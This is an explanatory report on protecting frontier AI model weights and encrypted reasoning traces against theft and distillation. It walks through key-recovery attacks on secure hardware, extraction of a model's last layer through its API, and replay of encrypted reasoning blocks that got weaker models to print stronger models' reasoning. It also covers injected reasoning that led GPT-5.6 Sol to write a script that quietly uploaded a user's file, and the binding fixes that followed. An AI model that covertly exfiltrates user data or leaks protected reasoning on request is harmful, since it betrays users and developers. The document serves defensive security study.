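Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds, which depends on the keys that sign the attestations. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published an attack they named TEE.fail. They placed a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover signing keys. With those keys, an attacker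 could forge an attestation for an unprotected machine. The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD regard such attacks as outside the scope of their products' protections.

Attestation also shows only which program is running, so the fingerprint will still match if the approved program has a flaw that leaks the weights. The time a computation takes can reveal secrets too, so Nvidia disables precise timers and detailed performance tracing in confidential mode.

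### Computing without decrypting

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to decrypt the weights at all. A computer adds or multiplies encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. For example, adding the encrypted forms of 3 and 4 gives an encrypted form of 7.

Running a model this way takes much more storage and time. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for running language models on encrypted data, packs 32,768 numbers into one encrypted object. In the usual form, the object consists of two polynomials, here with 65,536 coefficients each, and a coefficient can be 1,763 bits long. At that length, the object takes up about 29 megabytes, or 880 bytes for each number that would otherwise take two. A trillion weights encrypted at that rate could fill 880 terabytes. The method also allows only addition and multiplication, so the program has to approximate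 every other function in the model, which adds work and errors.

The largest model in *Cachemir*'s experiments has 8 billion weights, less than 1% of a trillion. Adding hardware doesn't necessarily help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Cerium, ran more slowly on eight consumer GPUs than on four because the links between the chips were too slow. *TurboFHE* divides the work better, but it is designed to hide a customer's data from the server. Hiding the weights as well would be slower, since multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. Frontier developers therefore can't yet use this method to serve their largest models.

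### How well developers guard their weights

Most thefts of model weights would not involve breaking encryption. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, now the standard reference. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The report also defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

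| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Level 5 is still largely a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write out its requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

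Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Two people have to approve access to the weights, and machines run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes a file that large slow to steal. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying 2 terabytes would take more than two days, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to make them low enough to work even against an attacker who had already taken over much of its systems.

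Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls, including these three along with hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. It excludes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown flaws, from its scope. A security researcher's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limit on outgoing data has known gaps.

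In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). That is a fair objection to the exact score, but it matters less to the general finding, because Anthropic wrote in its own report that no frontier developer, including itself, can reliably stop the most capable state attackers.

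Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security at roughly level 4 for models capable enough to replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or to fully automate the work of large research teams. But the company says it cannot commit to following these industry-wide recommendations on its own, because less careful competitors would continue developing models.

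Stronger security would also slow the developers' own work. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can see, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic has begun to test how much of a burden this would be. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, and it now plans to run some models for customers or staff in isolated environments "in the near future".

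### Why distillation gets around all this

None of these measures stops distillation, even if the encryption works perfectly. A distiller trains a model on the answers that the server sends to every customer, and doesn't need the weights.

Distillation and weight theft look different from inside a data centre, as a rough calculation shows. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 ran to 2,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, the total was 128 gigabytes of text, a sixteenth of the size of a trillion-weight model. That is about 5 megabytes for each of the 24,000 accounts, roughly the size of a phone photo. On Lambert's higher estimate of the length of an exchange, the total is between 640 gigabytes and 1.6 terabytes, which approaches the size of the weights. Even then, the text would have left through the API as ordinary responses to users.

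A limit on outgoing data restricts distillers and legitimate users alike, so a limit strict enough to stop distillation would also keep paying customers from getting the outputs they need.

An incident in April 2026 also shows that a model's outputs can be exposed while its weights stay safe. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. According to the commentary on the August report, nobody accessed the weights. Anthropic did not accuse the contractors of distillation, but they could have collected the models' answers.

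A rival can also learn how a model was made. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, so there is no single file to secure. Someone can reveal some of it to a rival in a brief conversation.

### When answers reveal weights

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the weights of the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models from the probabilities that the API returned with its answers.

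The method relies on a bottleneck at the end of a language model. The model first reduces a text $p$ to a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$, called its hidden state. Its last layer, a table of weights $W$, then turns these into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

If the vocabulary has $l$ tokens, $W$ has $l$ rows and $h$ columns. There are many more tokens than hidden numbers. In the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is 8,192.

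Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and two hidden numbers, $a$ and $b$, and its last layer gives the tokens scores of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. The third score would equal the sum of the first two for every question. Someone who plotted each set of scores as a point in three dimensions would find that the points lie on one plane, and would know that the model had only two hidden numbers. They could also learn something about $W$ from the tilt of the plane.

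The same reasoning works at full size. Put the scores from $n$ different texts side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then

$$Q = W H$$

where the columns of $H$ are the hidden states. However many texts there are, $Q$ can have at most $h$ independent columns, so once $n$ exceeds $h$ the new columns are combinations of the old ones. Counting the independent columns gives $h$. Carlini and colleagues checked this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with 2,048 hidden numbers, and the count stopped rising at 2,048.

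A standard operation called singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into $Q = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. Keeping the $h$ significant columns gives

$$U\Sigma = W G$$

for some unknown matrix $G$ with $h$ rows and $h$ columns. This is the last layer in a different system of coordinates. Outputs alone can't settle which system the developer used, because a model could use different coordinates inside and still give exactly the same scores. On the largest LLaMA model, after allowing for $G$, the typical error was 0.00005. A layer filled with random numbers would have been off by about 0.02.

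Commercial APIs did not return the full list of scores, but some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the score of any token. Combining these two features made it possible to reconstruct the full list. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, which had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. For under $200, they found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction beforehand and helped confirm that it worked, and the researchers then deleted the data.

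The result was surprising because many people had assumed that an API revealed no exact weights. But the last layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, it has about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. The layers before it are not a single multiplication, so the same algebra does not recover their weights. Older methods could copy small networks in full, but Carlini and colleagues explain that these methods do not scale to commercial language models, which are far larger, take words instead of adjustable numbers as input, and contain components the methods can't handle.

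OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Restricting access to the probabilities also hinders distillation somewhat, because a student model needs more examples when it has only text, but it doesn't prevent training on that text, which is the main way to distill a model.

### Weights on other companies' machines

Frontier developers often run their models in data centres owned by other companies, which they have to trust with the weights. Anthropic's commitments cover theft by corporate espionage teams. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that the weights can be no safer than the cloud provider that holds them. The post doesn't show that any provider has tried to steal weights. Anthropic expects the problem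 to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres, partly because it is building its own.

Confidential computing suits this situation well in principle, since it lets the owner of the weights use a machine without trusting its operator. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. The standard is at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used made-up attestation evidence rather than evidence from real chips. The operator could also carry out an attack like TEE.fail, because the server is in the operator's building.

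The risk is greater if the customer runs the model on its own premises, as a bank might to keep its records in-house. Confidential computing could keep the weights secret, and the reasoning too if the approved program returned only summaries. But this arrangement could also make distillation easier to hide, because the bank's requests would no longer pass through the developer's servers. Unless the program limited or reported them, the bank could ask the model millions of questions without the developer noticing.

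### Why the weights still need protecting

Someone who steals the weights has the original model, without the developer's request limits and classifiers, so they don't need to distill it. They can also read every reasoning trace in full, since the model generates them in plain text before the developer's software encrypts or summarises them. If they want a smaller, cheaper model, the stolen one is an ideal teacher because it provides complete probabilities for every token.

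Developers have a reason to improve weight security and defences against distillation together. Anthropic's August report warns that stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. A state-backed rival that can no longer get what it wants through the API may turn to hacking, and developers admit they are weakest against such attackers.

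## How reasoning is encrypted, how that failed and how it was repaired

### Why the customer carries the reasoning

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning trace as readable text. Starting with Claude 4, customers instead received a summary and an encrypted copy of the trace, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from Amazon Web Services, which sells access to Claude.

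Many API conversations are stored only on the customer's machine, so the developer has to keep the reasoning trace there between requests, even though the customer is not supposed to read it. The server keeps nothing that it could use for the next request, so the customer's program sends the whole conversation again each time. Some customers insist that the server keep nothing. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* explains that under a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic stores nothing from the reasoning feature once it has returned the response.

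The model needs its earlier trace most when it uses tools. A coding model may reason for a while, output an instruction to run a test, and stop. The customer's program runs the test and sends the result in a new request. Without the earlier reasoning, that request would contain the test result but not the plan behind the test. A long task can involve hundreds of such requests.

Leaving storage to customers also saves the developer money and trouble. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) adds that blocks that work anywhere let a developer move a conversation between models without losing the reasoning.

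The privacy reason has become weaker at Anthropic. According to the company's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.1 requires 30-day data retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception, so Anthropic already holds most of these conversations for a month. But an archive for investigating abuse is not designed to find the right trace just before a model starts answering, and a customer may return to a conversation after more than 30 days.

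### One block, two requests

In the earlier example, the customer's program asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It sends the question with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model, here that it is a maths tutor) and an empty list of tools. The model writes its trace and the answer, 21. The server then picks a nonce, a number used only once, and feeds the nonce, the trace and its secret key into the cipher, which produces an encrypted text and an authentication tag. The server packs these into a block, sends the block with the answer, and can then delete the trace.

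When the customer asks for the least common multiple, the program sends all of this back with the new question. The server checks the tag, decrypts the block and returns the readable trace to its place in the conversation. The model multiplies 1071 by 462, divides by the 21 it has already found and answers 23,562. The server encrypts the new reasoning in a second block, and the program would send both blocks with a third question.

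The customer pays for a trace as output when the model writes it and again as input each time the program sends it back. Anthropic charges the same even when the block comes without a summary. The program must return the block complete and unmodified, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*.

### What a block contains

No developer had published a detailed description of its encryption by July 2026. The best public account was *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), who spent a weekend in May examining encrypted reasoning blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. He could not look inside the servers, so he changed parts of the blocks, sent them back and observed how the servers responded.

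| Part of the block | Purpose | How sure Green could be |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted text | Holds the trace | Fairly sure: it grew when the model reasoned for longer |
| Authentication tag | Reveals changes | Fairly sure: changing the encrypted data always caused an error |
| Nonce | Makes two encryptions of the same text look different | Probable: Anthropic's blocks contain 12-byte values, a common size for nonces |
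| Type of cipher | Determines how the key scrambles the text | Guesswork: GCM or ChaCha at Anthropic, the Fernet format at OpenAI |

Green found no real digital signature in Anthropic's blocks, although the field is called "signature". A digital signature lets anyone check who produced a text, but only the developer needs to check these blocks, so a tag computed with a secret key is enough. The parts of a block are also tied together, so a block assembled from pieces of two genuine ones fails the check. Panfilov and colleagues write that a block can also have a header that identifies the model, the version and the key, depending on the developer.

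Green thought that 12 bytes was probably a bit short for a nonce. He did not say why, but the usual worry is repetition. With ciphers of this kind, a single repetition under the same key can reveal how two texts differ. If a server picks nonces at random from the $2^{96}$ possible values, the chance that two of $N$ blocks share one is about $N^2/2^{97}$, or six in a million for a trillion blocks. The risk is small, but it depends on how many keys the developer uses, since a separate key for every customer would make $N$ much smaller for each of them.

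### Genuine blocks in the wrong place

All of Green's attempts to alter the encrypted data failed. He then sent back unaltered blocks out of order, in a different conversation, and even in a conversation on somebody else's account, and the servers accepted them. OpenAI's blocks also worked with different OpenAI models, while the Claude models were stricter.

Green concluded that each company was probably using one global key for all its customers, because a key specific to one account could not decrypt another account's block. This behavior does not prove there was a single key, since a server would behave the same way if it looked up a separate key for each block without checking that the block belonged to the account sending it. If there was one key, anyone who stole it could read the reasoning in every block they obtained, including blocks from customers who had asked for zero data retention.

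A server might accept a block without the block affecting the model's output. To test this, Green had GPT-5.5 reason about a social security number, then moved the block to a new conversation on another account. The model produced the number there, although nobody had mentioned it in that conversation. When he told the model in the first conversation to keep the data out of its answers, it mostly did so in the second one too. The test showed that reasoning could be moved between accounts, but Green could not get the model to reveal it at will. He suspected that some wording would work and left others to find it.

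Green reported his findings to both companies before publishing. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and by the time he sent his scripts, it was too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn programmers in its documentation. Its view was reasonable, given that Green called the results mostly disappointing. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts before someone found a way to exploit them.

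### What length and timing reveal

Encryption hides a text's content but usually not its length. Every three bytes of data become four printable characters, so a block of 4,000 characters holds about 3,000 bytes, or roughly 750 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI also reports the number of reasoning tokens, and anyone can time the response.

Green showed that the size of the blocks can reveal a secret. He put a secret in a model's instructions, told the model not to disclose it, and got the model to reason for a long time if a given bit of the secret was 1 and briefly if it was 0. The visible answer was the same in both cases. In 80 trials, ten for each bit of an eight-bit secret, block size separated the ones from the zeros. Response time gave a very similar signal, which would work even in an ordinary chat window, where the user never sees a block.

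A company that hides passwords or confidential rules in a chatbot's instructions should worry about this, but a distiller gains little from it. A trace of 10,000 tokens contains about 320,000 bits, so recovering it one bit at a time would take about that many requests, even if every measurement were right. A distiller can, however, use the length to identify questions that are hard for the teacher. A developer could pad all blocks to a few standard sizes, but the token count and response time would still vary. Green saw no way to fix the problem in the encryption itself. Instead, the model would have to decide whether a request was acceptable before reasoning about it, and that decision often requires reasoning.

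### The campaign of July 2026

Green published his post on 29 May. In the first week of July, OpenAI saw the first signs of a campaign that used replayed blocks to extract reasoning. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), an article on the news site CyberScoop, reports that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in plain text. Activity rose gradually until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 requests fitting the pattern from 4,000 users. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it stopped the campaign that day.

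At four requests per user over the two days, a usage limit on each account would have caught nobody. The operators probably obtained a modest amount of reasoning. If all 16,000 requests had yielded traces of 10,000 tokens each, the total would be 160 million tokens, or 2.5% of the text on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1. OpenAI may have interrupted the operators while they were still scaling up.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators did not break the company's encryption or get into a database. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether the rest was connected. It published no evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons. The attribution is consistent with Anthropic's separate report that Moonshot and DeepSeek had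 exploited its handling of encrypted reasoning. Green's post had been public for a month when the campaign began, but nobody has shown that the operators learned the method from it.

OpenAI banned accounts, tightened sign-up and fixed the bug that had let users decrypt a block outside the conversation it came from. It also warned the Frontier Model Forum that other developers' models had the same weakness.

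### Reading the traces of three developers' models

Panfilov and colleagues, who are academic and industry researchers, confirmed this independently. In early July they tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that blocks could move between models as well as between conversations and customers. All the Gemini models they tested accepted one another's blocks. The Claude models did too, except that only Fable 5 accepted blocks from Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from one another and from earlier generations, while the older OpenAI models they tested accepted only their own.

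Green's observation became a practical attack because one model's block could be given to another. Developers train their strongest models to refuse requests for their reasoning, but they had put less of this training into cheaper models from the same family. When the researchers gave a strong model's block to a weaker one, the server decrypted it as usual, and the weaker model could be prompted to copy out the text. The strong model never received a suspicious request. A single fixed request worked every time on the weaker Claude model. OpenAI's weaker model refused more often, so the researchers had to vary their approach and try repeatedly.

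Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with their copies, so they checked the copies' lengths against the number of reasoning tokens that the API reported for billing. For each model, they recovered the traces from 120 programming problems and divided the length of each copy by the reported length. They report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three developers, with between 82% and 89% of the copies within 5% of the reported length. The copies were about five times as long as the summaries that customers normally get.

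A model that was paraphrasing or inventing the reasoning would be unlikely to match the original length so consistently, although these figures don't prove that the wording was exact. The style also suggests that the text is genuine. Some of the recovered GPT-5 reasoning consists of clipped, half-grammatical fragments like those other researchers had already seen in the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models. A weaker model making something up would more likely have written tidy sentences.

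The researchers estimated that copying out 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each would cost about $720. Generating those traces with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost $3,000 at $25 per million output tokens, so decryption would raise a distiller's bill by about a quarter. A distiller could avoid the $3,000 by using some of the thousands of session logs that programmers had published with the encrypted blocks still in them. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 such blocks, some of which held private data and passwords.

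Replayed blocks could also add harmful content to a conversation. The researchers had one OpenAI model reason about an instruction to send copies of users' files to an outside server, then moved the block containing that reasoning into a conversation with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked for a script to edit a presentation, Sol wrote one that also uploaded the file. Nothing in the visible conversation mentioned this. The block passed authentication because an OpenAI model had written it, and Sol treated it as its own earlier thinking.

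The cipher worked in all these cases, but the encrypted blocks were not bound to their original context, so the servers accepted genuine blocks in any conversation, on any account and often with other models.

Before publishing in August, the researchers told the three developers about the attacks, along with Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. All the developers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. In May, Anthropic had seen no security implications in replayed blocks, but Green had shown only that they worked. The demonstration that anyone could use them to read top models' reasoning was evidently more persuasive.

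### A test on Kimi K3

Panfilov and colleagues also used the recovered traces to look for signs of distillation in other firms' models. They inserted the first 1% of an Opus 4.8 trace at the start of Kimi K3's reasoning on the same question and let K3 continue. They counted how many words and short phrases K3's final answer shared with the opening of Opus's answer.

On 29 of 30 difficult exam questions, the fragment made K3's answer more like Opus's. The average overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on science and mathematics questions and from 0.20 to 0.29 on the others. Thinking Machines' Inkling showed no significant change when it got the same fragments. K3's answers also didn't become significantly more like Inkling's when it got a fragment of Inkling's reasoning, so the effect doesn't come simply from inserting another model's text.

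A model trained on Claude's reasoning would plausibly react like this, but the researchers say the test cannot establish that K3 was. The sample is small, the traces may not be accurate copies, and the researchers did not control how other companies ran the models. K3 may also have picked up Claude's style from the many Claude answers on the web, or from the readable traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The finding somewhat strengthens the accusations against Moonshot. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Panfilov and colleagues published their method and results, so others can check them for mistakes.

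### Binding a block to its context

The repair is to make the tag depend on where the block came from as well as on what it contains. Standard ciphers already allow this. Besides the text to encrypt, they accept associated data, which they do not encrypt but include when they compute the tag. The developers have not published their exact designs, but a scheme with the same effect could look like this:

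$$(c,\,t) = \mathrm{Enc}_K(n,\; r,\; a), \qquad a = \big(H(h),\; o,\; m\big)$$

Here $K$ is the key, $n$ the nonce, $r$ the reasoning trace, $c$ the encrypted text and $t$ the tag. The associated data $a$ contains a fingerprint $H(h)$ of the conversation history $h$ (everything before the block), the customer's organisation $o$ and the model $m$ that wrote the trace. The hash function $H$ produces a completely different fingerprint if a single character of $h$ changes.

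When the block comes back, the server works out the associated data afresh. It hashes the messages that now stand in front of the block, takes the organisation from the customer's login and reads the model's name from the block's header. Calling the result $a'$, it computes

$$\mathrm{Dec}_K(n,\,c,\,t,\,a') = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } a' = a \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The server also checks whether the customer's current model is allowed to read traces written by $m$. The customer can't bypass this check by relabelling the block, because the tag covers the label.

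In the example, $h$ consists of the tutor's instructions, the empty list of tools and the first question. The request for the least common multiple comes after the block, so $h$ stays the same and the server accepts the block. If someone rewrites the instructions to make the tutor copy out its notes, $H(h)$ changes and the server rejects the block. The second block's history also includes the first answer, so changing that answer would invalidate only the second block, while changing the first question would invalidate both.

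The table compares this scheme with the behaviour that Anthropic documents for its newest models. For altered blocks it gives Green's result from May.

| Change between two requests | What no longer matches | What Anthropic's API does |
|---|---|---|
| One character of the encrypted text | Tag | Returns an error |
| Instructions, tools or an earlier message | $H(h)$ | Returns an error, or drops the block if the customer has chosen that |
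| Block moved to another conversation | $H(h)$ | The same |
| Block moved to an unrelated account | $o$ | Drops the block without an error |
| Switch to a model that may not read the block | Permission for $m$ | Drops the block without an error |
| New question at the end | Nothing | Accepts the block |

Binding a block to every earlier word gets in the way of honest customers, who shorten long conversations, try out different continuations or switch to a cheaper model halfway. Panfilov and colleagues therefore proposed a looser link, in which each block depends on the user, the session and the block before it:

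$$\tau_{i+1} = H\big(\text{user} \,\|\, \text{session} \,\|\, H(\tau_i \,\|\, s_2) \,\|\, s_1\big)$$

The sign $\|$ joins pieces of text, $\tau_i$ stands for the reasoning in block $i$, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are extra values mixed into the hash. The resulting fingerprint goes into the next block's associated data. The developer would also keep a compact fingerprint of the whole session, so it could still verify the remaining blocks after a customer deleted some old ones.

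This would stop a distiller from using a single captured block but, as the researchers acknowledge, not from replaying a whole conversation in order. As written, the formula also leaves out the system prompt and the tools, so it would not detect a change to the instructions. The researchers also suggest that a server never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, that would break ordinary use, because a program resends the first block with every later question.

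A developer could also keep the traces on its own servers and give the customer only a random reference number. Panfilov and colleagues call this a robust fix, but note that it needs more storage and makes the API more complicated. Customers would no longer hold the encrypted text, so a stolen key would not open the logs on their machines. But the server would still have to check that the number belonged to the conversation, or people could replay numbers as they had replayed blocks. This approach also doesn't suit customers who want the developer to store nothing.

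### What Anthropic and OpenAI deployed

Anthropic calls its version "preserved thinking" and introduced it with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It chose the strict form, in which a block depends on the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message. Anthropic said it did this because distillers were commonly editing the conversation in front of a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. A program that sends back a changed history gets an error that the block "is bound to a different conversation".

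At first the check applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. Older accounts are still exempt on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, the check covers all accounts. The phased start gave established customers time to rewrite their software, but it also made older accounts more valuable to distillers.

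The rules on switching models prevent people from using weaker models to extract a stronger model's reasoning. Fable 5.1 and some newer models can read reasoning blocks from Fable 5.1, but earlier models can't. If a customer moves a conversation from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the API doesn't pass Fable's reasoning to Opus. The customer's program still has the block, so Fable can read it again when the customer switches back.

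The last repair was to bind each block of encrypted reasoning to an account. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that blocks from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one, and the same rule now covers Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. An account here usually means a whole organisation, so colleagues can still share a conversation. Anthropic says the rule keeps a leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside it. The rule also stops banned distillers from using their harvested transcripts in new accounts.

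Older models have less protection because every Claude model can still read blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and their predecessors, a group that includes most of the Claude models in the August study. Panfilov and colleagues recommended retiring the old keys, which would make all previously published blocks permanently unreadable but also break customers' saved sessions. Anthropic has kept compatibility between the older models. If the August attack no longer works on them, it is probably because of some other defence, such as classifiers that detect extraction or stricter training to refuse.

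OpenAI introduced a similar link with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its API ties reasoning to the messages before it, and if a customer edits one of those messages, the API drops all the reasoning that followed, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), a software developer's commentary on OpenAI's report. Anthropic's API returns an error by default, which is inconvenient but shows the programmer what went wrong. With OpenAI's method, the program keeps running, and the model may do worse without the programmer knowing why.

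In OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier turns succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. Neither figure isolates the effect of binding, because both companies introduced other defences around the same time.

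### What encryption cannot prevent

A distiller can also follow all the rules by keeping the same account and model, leaving the history untouched, and adding a message at the end that asks the model to write out its earlier reasoning. Then $a' = a$, and the server decrypts the block, as it must for any honest customer, so the model has the full trace in its context when it reads the request. Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" for this reason, and no change to the cipher or the keys would fix this.

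Binding still makes the distiller's work harder. He has to send his request to the strong model, which has the most training in refusing it, and from the account that generated the reasoning, where the developer can see both steps. But whether the request succeeds depends on the model's training and on any classifiers that check its answer. Panfilov and colleagues list training models to refuse such requests as future work.

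A developer could limit how long the reasoning is exposed by deleting it after each turn, which Alibaba's Qwen models offer as an option. Later messages could then no longer extract it, but the model would have to redo its reasoning for each follow-up question. The model would also still have access to the reasoning while writing the current answer, so a customer could ask it to include the reasoning there.

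## How much a summary of the reasoning gives away

A distiller who cannot get a model's reasoning trace still gets the answer and usually a summary of the reasoning. The benefit of hiding the trace is therefore how much better a student trained on full traces performs than the best student a distiller could train on what customers see. Several groups measured this difference in 2026, and their results range from about ten percentage points to almost nothing.

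### Tests by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic trained a student model on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix. The student scored 80.4% when trained on full traces and 71.8% when trained on summaries, so it failed on about 30% fewer problems with full traces.

The benefit of training on summaries depended on the student model's initial ability. A student that could already fix 70% of the problems gained almost nothing from them, while one that started at 40% gained nearly four fifths as much as it did from the full traces.

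OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) describes a similar comparison for cyber skills. A teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra did programming and defensive security work. Two students started as copies of one model. One trained on the teacher's full traces and the other on the summaries that customers see, and both then received light reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them on SEC-bench Pro and on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components. The scores appear in a Japanese press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

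| Test | Reasoning budget (tokens) | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | about 520,000 | before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | about 520,000 | after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 | before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 | after | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | about 16,000 | after | 18.0% | 13.6% |

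At the largest budget, the student trained on full traces scored higher than the one trained on summaries on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning widened its lead on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8 points and narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8. It also raised the summary-trained student's score on SEC-bench Pro by 29 points, more than twice the original 11.8-point gap. A rival with only the summaries would be behind on these tests but could still improve through reinforcement learning.

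At the small budget of 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better. Raising the budget to 520,000 tokens added 22.4 points to the ExploitBench score of the student trained on full traces, but only 8.2 to the score of the student trained on summaries. Full traces probably teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough tokens to finish. A student trained on summaries reaches an answer sooner. So a firm that wants to sell a cheap model with short reasoning may lose little by having only summaries.

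OpenAI concluded that a large number of full traces can teach a student model skills beyond the work recorded in them, even if that work was permitted. This is consistent with the tasks used, since the teacher's security work was defensive and ExploitBench measures attacks. OpenAI said it would repeat the comparison with other students and training methods.

### Reconstructing the trace

A distiller can get more out of a summary by using it to rebuild the full reasoning, which is called trace reconstruction, than by training on it directly. A summary of how a model found the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 might mention only that the model divided repeatedly and kept the remainders. Given that sentence and the answer, 21, a small language model can write out the three divisions, because filling in the steps of a known method is much easier than finding the method. The reconstructed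 reasoning doesn't have to match what the teacher wrote, as long as a student can learn from it.

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to reconstruct a reasoning trace from the question, answer and summary. For training data, they used traces from an open-weight reasoning model, which anyone can read, and had another model summarise them. They then applied the reconstruction model to the outputs of the teacher they wanted to copy, and fine-tuned students on the reconstructed traces. The open-weight model could be much weaker than the teacher, because its traces only had to show what a long trace looks like.

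One of the teachers was DeepSeek's R1. Its traces are public, so Zhang and colleagues could compare the reconstructions with the originals, which averaged 6,131 tokens. When asked to fill in the steps, a model without special training wrote only about 980 tokens, while the trained one wrote about 4,970. Training also raised the token overlap with the real traces from 35 to 53 out of 100. The students' scores are more informative than overlap, because two texts about the same problem share many words whether or not the reasoning is sound.

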